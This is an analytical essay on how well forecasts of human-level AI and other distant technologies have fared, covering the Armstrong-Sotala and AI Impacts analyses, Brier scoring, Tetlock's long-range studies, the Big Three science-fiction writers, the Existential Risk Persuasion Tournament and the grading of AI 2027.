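Not everyone who cites the paper has seen the correction. Ten years later, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), still quotes the finding that expert forecasts were indistinguishable from non-expert ones. That sentence is in the original paper's abstract, where anyone who reads only the paper will find it.

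The correction doesn't show that experts are accurate either. In AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, the median date in forecasts made since 2000 was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. AGI researchers may know something their colleagues don't, or the gap may come from the same self-selection that affects surveys. According to AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, this gap of roughly two decades is about the most that such self-selection could explain, and real expertise is hard to rule out as the cause.

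### "Always twenty years away"

People often joke that AI is always twenty years away. The usual explanation is that this distance suits forecasters because it is close enough to make the work seem important and far enough away that they will have retired before anyone checks.

The 2012 study seemed to support the joke that AI is always twenty years away, since 36 percent of its forecasts fell in a ten-year window around twenty years ahead. After the correction, the same share fell in a fifteen-year window, which is a weaker cluster. Armstrong still saw a clear preference for 10 to 25 years in every group except "everyone else". AI Impacts calls the evidence for a cluster around twenty years weak, and found little to suggest that a bias causes it. Some of the clustering may come from a preference for round numbers.

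Contrary to the joke, the predicted wait has changed from survey to survey. The median answer was 50 years away in Michie's 1972 survey. In the AI Impacts surveys, the date for machines that can do every task was about 45 years away in 2016 and 24 years away in 2023. *Forecasting AI Progress*, which counted 19 surveys, found that the combined dates had moved later after 2016, so the change hasn't all been in one direction. More recently, forecasts have moved sharply earlier. Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus forecasts for general AI went from 50 years away to five.

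Even a forecaster who did say "twenty years" every time might be reasonable. A radioactive atom with a half-life of twenty years that hasn't decayed after twenty years still has an even chance of lasting another twenty. Likewise, someone who thinks the missing insight is equally likely to come in any year should keep giving the same waiting time until it comes.

Whether repeated failure discredits a forecaster depends on how confident they were. If someone gave AI a 50 percent chance of arriving within twenty years in 1960, 1980 and 2000, and was right about the odds, the chance of three misses in a row was 0.5³, or 12.5 percent, which is only moderately bad luck. If they had said 90 percent each time, the chance would have been 0.1³, or one in a thousand, and we would have good reason to stop listening. Most old forecasts don't include a probability, so we can't tell how confident the forecaster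 was.

### Forecasting AI for the end of one's life

Another theory is that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, traces it to Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, published in The Technium. Maes noticed that some of her male colleagues hoped to live forever by moving their minds into computers. For a talk in 1993, she compared the dates they had predicted for this with the years in which they would turn seventy. According to Rodney Brooks, a colleague, the years matched for every one of them. Maes didn't publish the results or keep the data.

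In 2007 Kelly collected predictions of the "singularity", the moment when superhuman AI transforms the world. Assuming that everyone would live to 100, he found that half of the predicted dates fell within the forecaster's lifetime. This is a much weaker claim than Maes's, because a date can fall within someone's lifetime without being near the end of it. Kelly nevertheless proposed a general rule, the Maes-Garreau law, named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau.

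Armstrong and Sotala tested the stronger claim on 55 forecasts for which they could estimate how long the forecaster would live. Only 12 of the 55, or 22 percent, put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. About ten would do so by chance if the dates were spread evenly over the thirty years on either side of death. In an earlier count, reported in Armstrong's *AI timeline predictions: are we getting better?* (2012), Sotala assumed that people live to 80 and found 31 forecasts that put AI before the forecaster's death and 34 that put it after.

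If the law were true, older forecasters would also expect a shorter wait. In the edited collection, the correlation between age and waiting time is −0.017, which is practically zero. So forecasters of human-level AI don't seem to follow the law.

Maes may still have been right about her colleagues. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* suggests that wishful thinking would influence forecasts of uploading, which could directly save the forecaster's life, more than forecasts of a machine that does office work.

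### Whose forecasts end up in a collection

AI Impacts edited the MIRI collection from 95 forecasts down to 65. It removed survey results, duplicates, repeated forecasts by the same person within ten years, and some forecasts that weren't about general AI. It also added a few that the collectors had missed.

Some of the deleted entries show how easily a collector can introduce bias. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* describes a group of people who were apparently asked whether AI would come within 70 years, much later, or never. The collectors recorded "70 years" for everyone who chose the first answer and ignored everyone else. They also counted Kurzweil's side of his Turing-test bet with Kapor as a prediction, but not Kapor's.

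Even a careful collector would miss many late dates. Suppose ten people each write a book about the year 2050, and each expects AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, but most of the others will have no reason to, so a collector who reads all ten books will find mostly early dates. People who expect AI soon are also more likely to write about it, because they are more worried or excited, and publishers prefer surprising claims. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people and estimated that such effects make the median statement less than a decade too early.

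Muehlhauser's more basic objection is that the forecasts come from too few circles. About 70 percent of the individual forecasts in the edited collection come from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a tight-knit set of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. One of those futurists co-founded MIRI, which paid for the search and created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews. Muehlhauser suspects that collectors with friends in machine learning would have found fairly different forecasts.

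This seems to me the most damaging criticism of the whole exercise, because editing can't fix it.

A larger sample might show more. By 2018, AI Impacts knew of around 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI, including survey answers, so the 65 statements are a small part of what people have predicted.

### Why failures pile up before the event

Until human-level AI exists, every forecast whose date has passed is wrong, and nobody can yet judge the rest. A list of judged forecasts will therefore contain only failures, however good the forecasters are.

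An invented example makes this easier to see. Suppose that in 1980 three people forecast a machine, one in ten years, one in twenty and one in forty. Every ten years, three new people do the same. At the end of 2026 the machine still doesn't exist, and the record looks like this:

| Year of forecast | Ten years ahead | Twenty years ahead | Forty years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 1990, wrong | 2000, wrong | 2020, wrong |
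| 1990 | 2000, wrong | 2010, wrong | 2030, open |
| 2000 | 2010, wrong | 2020, wrong | 2040, open |
| 2010 | 2020, wrong | 2030, open | 2050, open |
| 2020 | 2030, open | 2040, open | 2060, open |

Eight of the forecasts gave dates that have already passed, and all eight were wrong. If the machine arrives in 2030, three of the remaining seven will be exactly right and the other four will have given too late a date. If it never arrives, all seven will be wrong. The first eight are wrong in either case, so nobody in 2026 could use their failure rate to decide whether to believe the forecasts for 2030.

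The failed forecasts, taken alone, also make it seem that the forecasters expected the machine sooner than they did. Every group of three made the same mix of forecasts, but half of the failed forecasts were for ten years ahead and only one was for forty. Four of the seven forecasts still open were for forty years ahead.

AI Impacts used a similar example to criticise Armstrong and Sotala, who took the resemblance between the 15 failed forecasts and the whole collection as a sign that recent forecasters were making the old mistakes. If forecasters' habits had never changed, the failures should have had shorter waiting times than the whole collection, as they do in the table. A close resemblance would suggest that habits had changed, with later forecasters giving fewer long waiting times than earlier ones.

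Comparing earlier and later forecasts directly is better, but the results are mixed. Forecasts from before and after 2000 have similar waiting times, though most of them were made within twenty years of each other. All six forecasts from before 1980 gave waiting times shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only one time in 64. Those six forecasters were probably more optimistic than later ones, but they probably weren't typical of their own time, because the researchers in Michie's survey were more cautious.

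Early pessimists are also missing from the graphs. Armstrong noticed that the collection had no forecasts from before the 1990s that put AI more than fifty years away. In the early decades, people who doubted that AI was coming tended to call it impossible, which left no date to plot. Later doubters were more willing to give an estimate, such as "in a century or two".

### From "wrong before" to "wrong now"

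Experts wrongly predicted thinking machines in the 1960s, but that doesn't show that today's predictions are wrong too, as people often argue. Scott Alexander examines this kind of argument on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, using the claim that fears about AI must be groundless because people once feared coffee for no good reason. The coffee story shows only that people sometimes worry needlessly. They have also worried too little, for instance about tobacco and leaded petrol. To judge which mistake is more likely, one would need to know how often each happens, using cases that nobody picked to make a point.

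Alexander admits that he had liked an equally weak argument for the other side. The argument was based on the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how one could happen. His mistake is a good reason not to be absolutely certain that something is impossible, but few people are that certain about AI.

A fair sample of AI forecasts would include predictions that machines would never do something. Dreyfus was wrong about everyday language, but he gave no date, so his mistake can't appear in a graph of dated forecasts. Such a graph can show that many optimists were wrong, but not that optimism is the more common mistake. The failed forecasts support Armstrong and Sotala's advice to be less certain, which means allowing for earlier dates as well as later ones.

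An old failure counts more heavily against a new forecast if both depend on the same premise. Someone who expects human-level AI soon because a program has mastered one difficult game is repeating an assumption that Deep Blue disproved. A forecast that extends a trend in the performance of trained networks depends on a different assumption, which may also be false, but Simon's failed forecast is hardly evidence about it.

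Today's forecasters would also be less credible if they gave the same waiting time whatever happened in the field. The similarity between forecasts from before and after 2000 hints that they might, but forecasts changed greatly between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Researchers do respond to events, although they may respond too much or too little.

The forecasters' own records would be the most direct evidence. Readers of Armstrong's 2012 post suggested looking at people who had forecast both human-level AI and milestones that machines had since reached, such as winning at chess. If those who expected AI soonest had consistently predicted the milestones too early, there would be good reason to discount their dates for AI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* proposed a similar check on its own respondents, who had expected machines to reach many milestones within ten years of 2016.

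Sarma and colleagues warn that people who are well calibrated on short, precise questions may do badly on long, vague ones. A forecaster's good record on milestones therefore gives only modest support to their date for human-level AI. A bad record would be stronger evidence against it, since someone who is always years too early about single tasks is unlikely to do better when forecasting all of them at once.

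## Scoring forecasts that take decades to come due

To compare forecasters' records, we need a rule that scores their probabilities against what happened. The most common rule is the Brier score, (f − x)², where f is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gives rain a 90 percent chance scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it rains and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster's overall score is the average across their forecasts. Someone who always says 50 percent gets 0.25.

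Under this rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes the chance is 70 percent and says so, she can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. She can expect 0.30 if she claims to be certain and 0.25 if she says 50 percent. Statisticians call a rule with this property "proper".

Checking calibration takes many forecasts. If a forecaster gives each of 20 events a 70 percent chance and only eight happen, she is off by 30 percentage points. Perfect calibration doesn't require much knowledge. Suppose one country in ten on a list will acquire nuclear weapons. Someone who gives every country 10 percent is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.09, where lower is better, without knowing which countries will acquire them. Someone who gives 80 percent to the right countries and 2 percent to the others scores about 0.004,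 even though her probabilities are too cautious.

### Three dates for one machine

Suppose that in 1970 two forecasters, Ada and Ben, each gave three probabilities for human-level AI. They agreed on a definition as strict as Muehlhauser's, which no machine has met by the end of 2026.

| Human-level AI by | Ada's forecast | Ben's forecast | Ada's Brier score | Ben's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
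| 1990 (didn't happen) | 30% | 5% | 0.09 | 0.0025 |
| 2010 (didn't happen) | 60% | 10% | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| 2030, if it happens | 90% | 20% | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| 2030, if it doesn't | 90% | 20% | 0.81 | 0.04 |

On the two dates that have passed, Ada averages 0.225 and Ben about 0.006, so Ben looks 36 times better. The final ranking depends on whether the machine arrives by 2030. If it does, Ada finishes ahead, with 0.15 against Ben's 0.22. If it doesn't, Ben finishes ahead, with 0.02 against Ada's 0.42.

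The two scores we already have also provide less evidence than they seem to. A machine that didn't exist by 2010 can't have existed by 1990, so once we know about 2010, the earlier date adds nothing. Ada gave a 40 percent chance that no machine would exist by 2010 and Ben gave 90 percent, so the result favours Ben by 2.25 to 1. Someone who had trusted them equally in 1970 should now be 69 percent confident in Ben's view. Treating the dates as two separate tests would wrongly give 3 to 1, because it counts the machine's absence up to 1990 twice.

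If ten unrelated events each favoured Ben by 2.25 to 1, together they would favour him by more than 3,000 to 1. Ten more dates for the same machine would not add evidence in this way, because they all depend on when that one machine arrives. A forecaster of human-level AI, or of the first synthetic cell, therefore gets one real test, however many dates she gives.

### Why old forecasts teach so little

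One could instead examine old forecasts on many topics. Muehlhauser tried this in 2019 and ran into vague wording, missing data and five other problems.

Forecasters rarely said how confident they were. Muehlhauser had already met this problem with *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. His *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016) discusses their list of 100 innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. A panel of eight experts later judged about 45 percent of the forecasts accurate. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates. This is ambiguous, but Muehlhauser thinks it means they expected that many to come true. They put another 25 innovations on a "less likely" list, with odds that imply chances of up to 83 percent, so they must have thought the innovations on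 the main list were more likely than that.

The estimate of how sure the forecasters were greatly affects their score. If they were 90 percent sure of each innovation, their Brier score is 0.45, much worse than if they had said 50 percent every time. If they were 60 percent sure, the same hits and misses would give them a score of 0.27.

The second problem is that there is usually no baseline. Nobody in 1967 asked other experts about the same 100 innovations. One of the best-rated forecasts was "pervasive business use of computers", and we can't tell how many informed people already expected it. Human hibernation for months or years was a bold guess, and it was among the worst-rated.

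Forecasters also had weak incentives to be accurate. Most old studies had no plan for checking the forecasts, and as far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the best-known studies ever checked them. Some researchers who did plan to check used improper scoring rules. For example, if the penalty were the gap between the forecast f and the outcome x, a forecaster who believed an event was 70 percent likely would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70 percent and 0.30 for reporting 100 percent.

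Even where one method did better than another, it is hard to know why. If a Delphi panel beat a group that extended trends, the panel might have had better forecasters. Researchers could rule this out by assigning people to methods at random, but very few studies were designed to do anything like that.

Finally, Muehlhauser wasn't sure how much even a good study would tell him about his employer's forecasts, because staff wrote them quickly and often about things with no past cases to count. The lack of past cases is an extreme problem for forecasts of artificial minds.

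### Tetlock's experts after twenty-five years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems in his Expert Political Judgment project, which began in the 1980s. He asked experts for probabilities and gave them fixed options, such as whether a country's borders would expand, contract or stay the same. Random guessing would get that question right a third of the time, which gave him a baseline for judging the experts.

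People often cite Tetlock's later remark that his experts' accuracy "declined toward chance five years out" as proof that long-range forecasting is hopeless. Muehlhauser points out that declining toward chance doesn't mean reaching it, and that the decline was smaller than he had assumed. Tarsney's *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* notes that the experts stayed significantly above chance. The original results also covered few forecasts of more than five years. Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project, which identified the first superforecasters, mostly asked about the next six months. About a year before a question closed, ordinary participants did roughly no better than chance at picking the likelier side, while superforecasters did much better.

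*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, and back the claim with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast border changes. Most of the 25-year forecasts had come due by 2022. Participants counted as experts if they worked on the subject professionally. Most participants spent only about a minute on each country.

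| Forecast | Experts | Other participants | Always "no change" | True average rate for every country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

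The last column is a hard baseline to beat because it uses the actual frequency of changes, which nobody could have known in advance. The nuclear experts beat it easily at 10 and 25 years. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72 percent to the countries that declared themselves nuclear powers and 9 percent to those that didn't, compared with 52 and 13 percent from other participants. Expertise made no difference in the forecasts about borders.

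So some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead, but the questions were probably easy. Tetlock and colleagues chose things that change slowly, to give forecasters "a sporting chance", and they admit to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up paper, reports how often a forecaster would rate a country that changed above one that didn't. For nuclear weapons over 25 years, specialists would do so 97 percent of the time and generalists 89 percent. The paper attributes such high figures to a mixture of easy questions and unusually gifted forecasters.

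The sample is also smaller than it looks. The main comparison between experts and others uses 126 combinations of country and period, but only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status, and Pakistan's tests followed India's within the same year. As with Ada and Ben, asking about North Korea at three dates doesn't provide three independent cases.

One event could have reversed the experts' lead on another question. In 1997 the experts put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years at 5 percent on average, while the others put it at 13 percent. The experts scored better because no nuclear weapons were used. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if they had been used by 2007, the experts would have scored worse, with 0.85 against 0.73 for the others.

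### Technology forecasts against random guesses

Tetlock's questions were about politics. In 2013, Fye and colleagues graded technology forecasts and concluded that long-term ones "have a worse success rate than a random guess" (quoted in Tarsney). Muehlhauser's employer then commissioned a follow-up on forecasts of ten years or more, which Mullins preregistered and completed in 2018.

Muehlhauser found neither study's random baseline convincing. Such a baseline is hard to construct. Suppose someone predicts that a technology will arrive in 20 years, and we count the forecast as right if it arrives within six years of that date. If the technology is sure to arrive in the next 30 years, with every year equally likely, the forecast has a 40 percent chance of being right by luck. If the range is 100 years, the chance is 12 percent. A forecaster who is right 25 percent of the time is therefore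 either worse than chance or about twice as good, depending on which range the grader assumes. Tetlock didn't have this difficulty because his questions had a fixed list of answers.

Mullins also treated every forecast as a prediction of the approximate year in which something would first happen, so a forecast that a device would exist "by 2000" could be marked wrong because the device arrived in 1980. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the study, but he thinks other researchers could regrade its forecasts.

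### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. Critics replied that past thinkers had been bad at predicting the future. As a simpler test, for *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, he asked Arb Research to grade the predictions of three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they are known as the genre's "Big Three", a reputation they earned for their stories rather than for the accuracy of their predictions.

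Arb collected about a third of their non-fiction, left out the fiction, and graded hundreds of predictions in about eight weeks. It also rated how far each prediction departed from what people expected at the time. The figures below cover predictions made at least 30 years ahead.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, without the ambiguous ones | Share right among difficult predictions |
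|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% |

In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would use phone screens to study documents and read passages from books, and that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars. He also expected ground vehicles to hover a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky called Asimov's record impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's bad.

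Readers disputed some of the grades, and Arb paid for corrections. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. The graders marked this wrong because they took him to mean travel for ordinary people, but one reader thought Sputnik and later flights proved him right. The graders had also marked as correct his forecast that a continent-wide electronic brain would control all aircraft. The same reader considered this a plain miss, and the graders agreed to change it to "ambiguous". Only 60 of Heinlein's predictions were graded right or wrong, so a few such changes would noticeably shift his percentage correct.

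The larger weakness is that the three writers gave no probabilities, and most of their predictions had no clear date. For those, Arb usually assumed the writer's average time horizon. Karnofsky didn't ask for estimates of confidence because he cared more about whether people could make non-obvious predictions that came true. He accepts that there is no clear benchmark for a good hit rate, so "fine" is his own judgement, and he had a stake in the answer. I think the study refutes the claim that such people are always hopeless at prediction, but it can't show how much to trust a particular date.

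In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Sempere cites it alongside a less favourable review by the programmer Dan Luu. Luu found that futurists who applied one big idea, such as Moore's law, to everything generally did badly even when the idea was correct. The accurate futurists knew their subject deeply and tended to learn from their mistakes.

Kurzweil is a useful case because graders have checked the predictions he made in 1999 for both 2009 and 2019. Karnofsky reports that about as many of the predictions for 2009 were true or weakly true as were false or weakly false. Of the predictions for 2019, 52 percent were outright false, and almost three times as many were false or weakly false as were true or weakly true.

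### Milestones instead of the distant event

Nobody wants to wait 25 years to find out whom to believe, so researchers also score forecasts of nearer events. The largest such test for AI comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 169 superforecasters and experts. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve:

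| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. If we treat the four results as yes-or-no questions, the experts' probabilities give an average Brier score of about 0.58 and the superforecasters' about 0.82. This grades the benchmark forecasts harshly, because it sets the threshold at the result AI achieved. The Olympiad question is a fairer test, and both groups did very badly on it.

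All four results came from the same improvement in language models, so anyone who expected it would have done well on every question. The experts' four wins should therefore not be counted separately.

The forecasters expected too much from clean energy, so they weren't simply too cautious about technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both clearly beat educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than simply predicting no change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, though it didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

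The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped to use this short-term accuracy to decide whose views about the long-term risk of catastrophe to trust, but the correlations between accuracy and those views were all close to zero. Nobody knows yet which long-term views are right, so this doesn't show that skill fails to carry over. But the accurate forecasters didn't share a view, so their record can't settle the disagreement. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with rewards for persuasive reasoning, had also barely moved either side.

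### AI forecasts graded in 2026

Forecasts for 2025 came due next. In the open survey run by AI Digest, the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI, according to AI Futures Project. Cotra scored her own answers on the blog Planned Obsolescence and found she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. Forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores in 2022, but these later forecasters, if anything, overestimated them, so raising the later forecasts to correct for the earlier mistake would have made them less accurate.

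*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI systems that automate AI research and soon afterwards become superintelligent. The group later graded its own forecast, and *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimates that progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. One of the larger misses was on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software. The forecasters expected the best score to rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 percent.

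They then used the 65 percent to adjust the later dates. At that pace, the rapid rise to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, or between mid-2028 and mid-2030 if computing power and staff also grow more slowly. The adjustment is a reasonable first guess, but it assumes that whatever held back test scores in 2025 will hold back automated research by the same proportion, and a year of test scores isn't enough evidence for that.

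The forecasting company FutureSearch studied the scenario in 2025 and expected slower progress. A year later, one of its forecasters found many of the scenario's specific predictions "scarily close" to reality and began revising his own forecasts. The scenario's creators and their critics drew opposite lessons from roughly the same year, and both could be right if what happened fell between their expectations.

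The annual State of AI Report has a longer record. It made 69 predictions between 2018 and 2025, each for the following year, and counts 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses. Its hit rate of 48 percent is better than chance, because most specific things one could predict about the next year don't happen, and someone who picked them at random would be right far less than half the time. Without probabilities or another forecaster to compare it with, we can't say how much better the report did.

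### When short-term accuracy carries over

Accurate forecasts of milestones are most informative when the same process leads to both the milestones and the distant event. If human-level AI will come from training larger networks with better algorithms, someone who consistently forecasts the results of that training correctly probably understands what determines when it will arrive. The nuclear experts, for example, were more accurate than the others after ten years and still more accurate after 25, presumably because the countries to watch already had weapons programmes or strong reasons to start one.

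Accuracy on early milestones is less likely to carry over to the final forecast if the last step differs from the earlier ones. A biochemist could correctly forecast every advance in membranes, protein production and RNA, and still be decades wrong about a synthetic cell, because the parts also have to work together. A better milestone would be two of these systems running and growing in step. Similarly, a forecaster of brain emulation should get more credit for predicting when a digital fly will remember its training than for predicting the next wiring map.

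Habits that help forecasters win short contests may also hurt them over decades. Sempere, himself a forecaster, gives the example of "things will change more slowly than you think," a rule that works well over months but may fail over longer periods. Scoring can also favor forecasters who predict no change. Suppose a catastrophe has a 2 percent chance of happening each year. One forecaster correctly says 2 percent every year, and another says zero. In each year without a catastrophe, the forecaster who said zero gets a perfect score, while the one who said 2 percent loses 0.0004. The chance of 20 such years in a row is about 67 percent, so the less accurate forecaster will usually be ahead after two decades.

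If the catastrophe then comes, the better forecaster's Brier score for that year is only slightly better, at 0.96 against the other's 1. The logarithmic score is much stricter. For an event that happens, it is −ln(f), where f is the stated chance, so a forecast of 2 percent scores 3.9 and a forecast of zero scores infinity. Tetlock and colleagues recommend it for rare disasters for this reason. It would also suit forecasts of the first artificial mind, because most forecasters could dismiss its arrival every year and keep a nearly perfect record until the year it happened.

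### Forecasts that change the outcome

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast of when an artificial mind will arrive may affect the outcome. Predicting an early date can attract money and talented people, who then bring the date forward. Warnings can have the same effect. Sempere quotes a 2023 post by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, about Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent years warning that advanced AI could kill everyone. Altman thought Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", because he got many people interested, helped DeepMind get funded and was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have meant this partly as a taunt, and we can't know what would have happened without Yudkowsky, but Altman was there at the time.

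A forecast can also lead people to prevent what it predicts. In 2024, Church and his colleagues warned that mirror bacteria might be possible in a decade or more, and they hoped that nobody would make any. If researchers heed the warning and no mirror bacteria exist in 2050, a simple score would penalize anyone who had forecast a high chance of their existing by then, though the forecast may have been sound and even useful.

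One remedy is a conditional forecast, such as a 60 percent chance of arrival by 2040 if no government restricts the work. If a government does restrict it, the scorer cancels the forecast instead of marking it wrong. This is fair to the forecaster, but it removes the cases in which people acted on the forecast, and we never learn what would have happened if they hadn't.

Rewards for accuracy can also fail over such long periods. Sempere imagines paying people to forecast whether AI will bring unimaginable wealth. A forecaster who says yes wins the prize only if that wealth arrives, when she would hardly need the money, so she has an incentive to say no. If the question is whether AI will kill everyone, nobody who correctly says yes will be alive to collect the prize.
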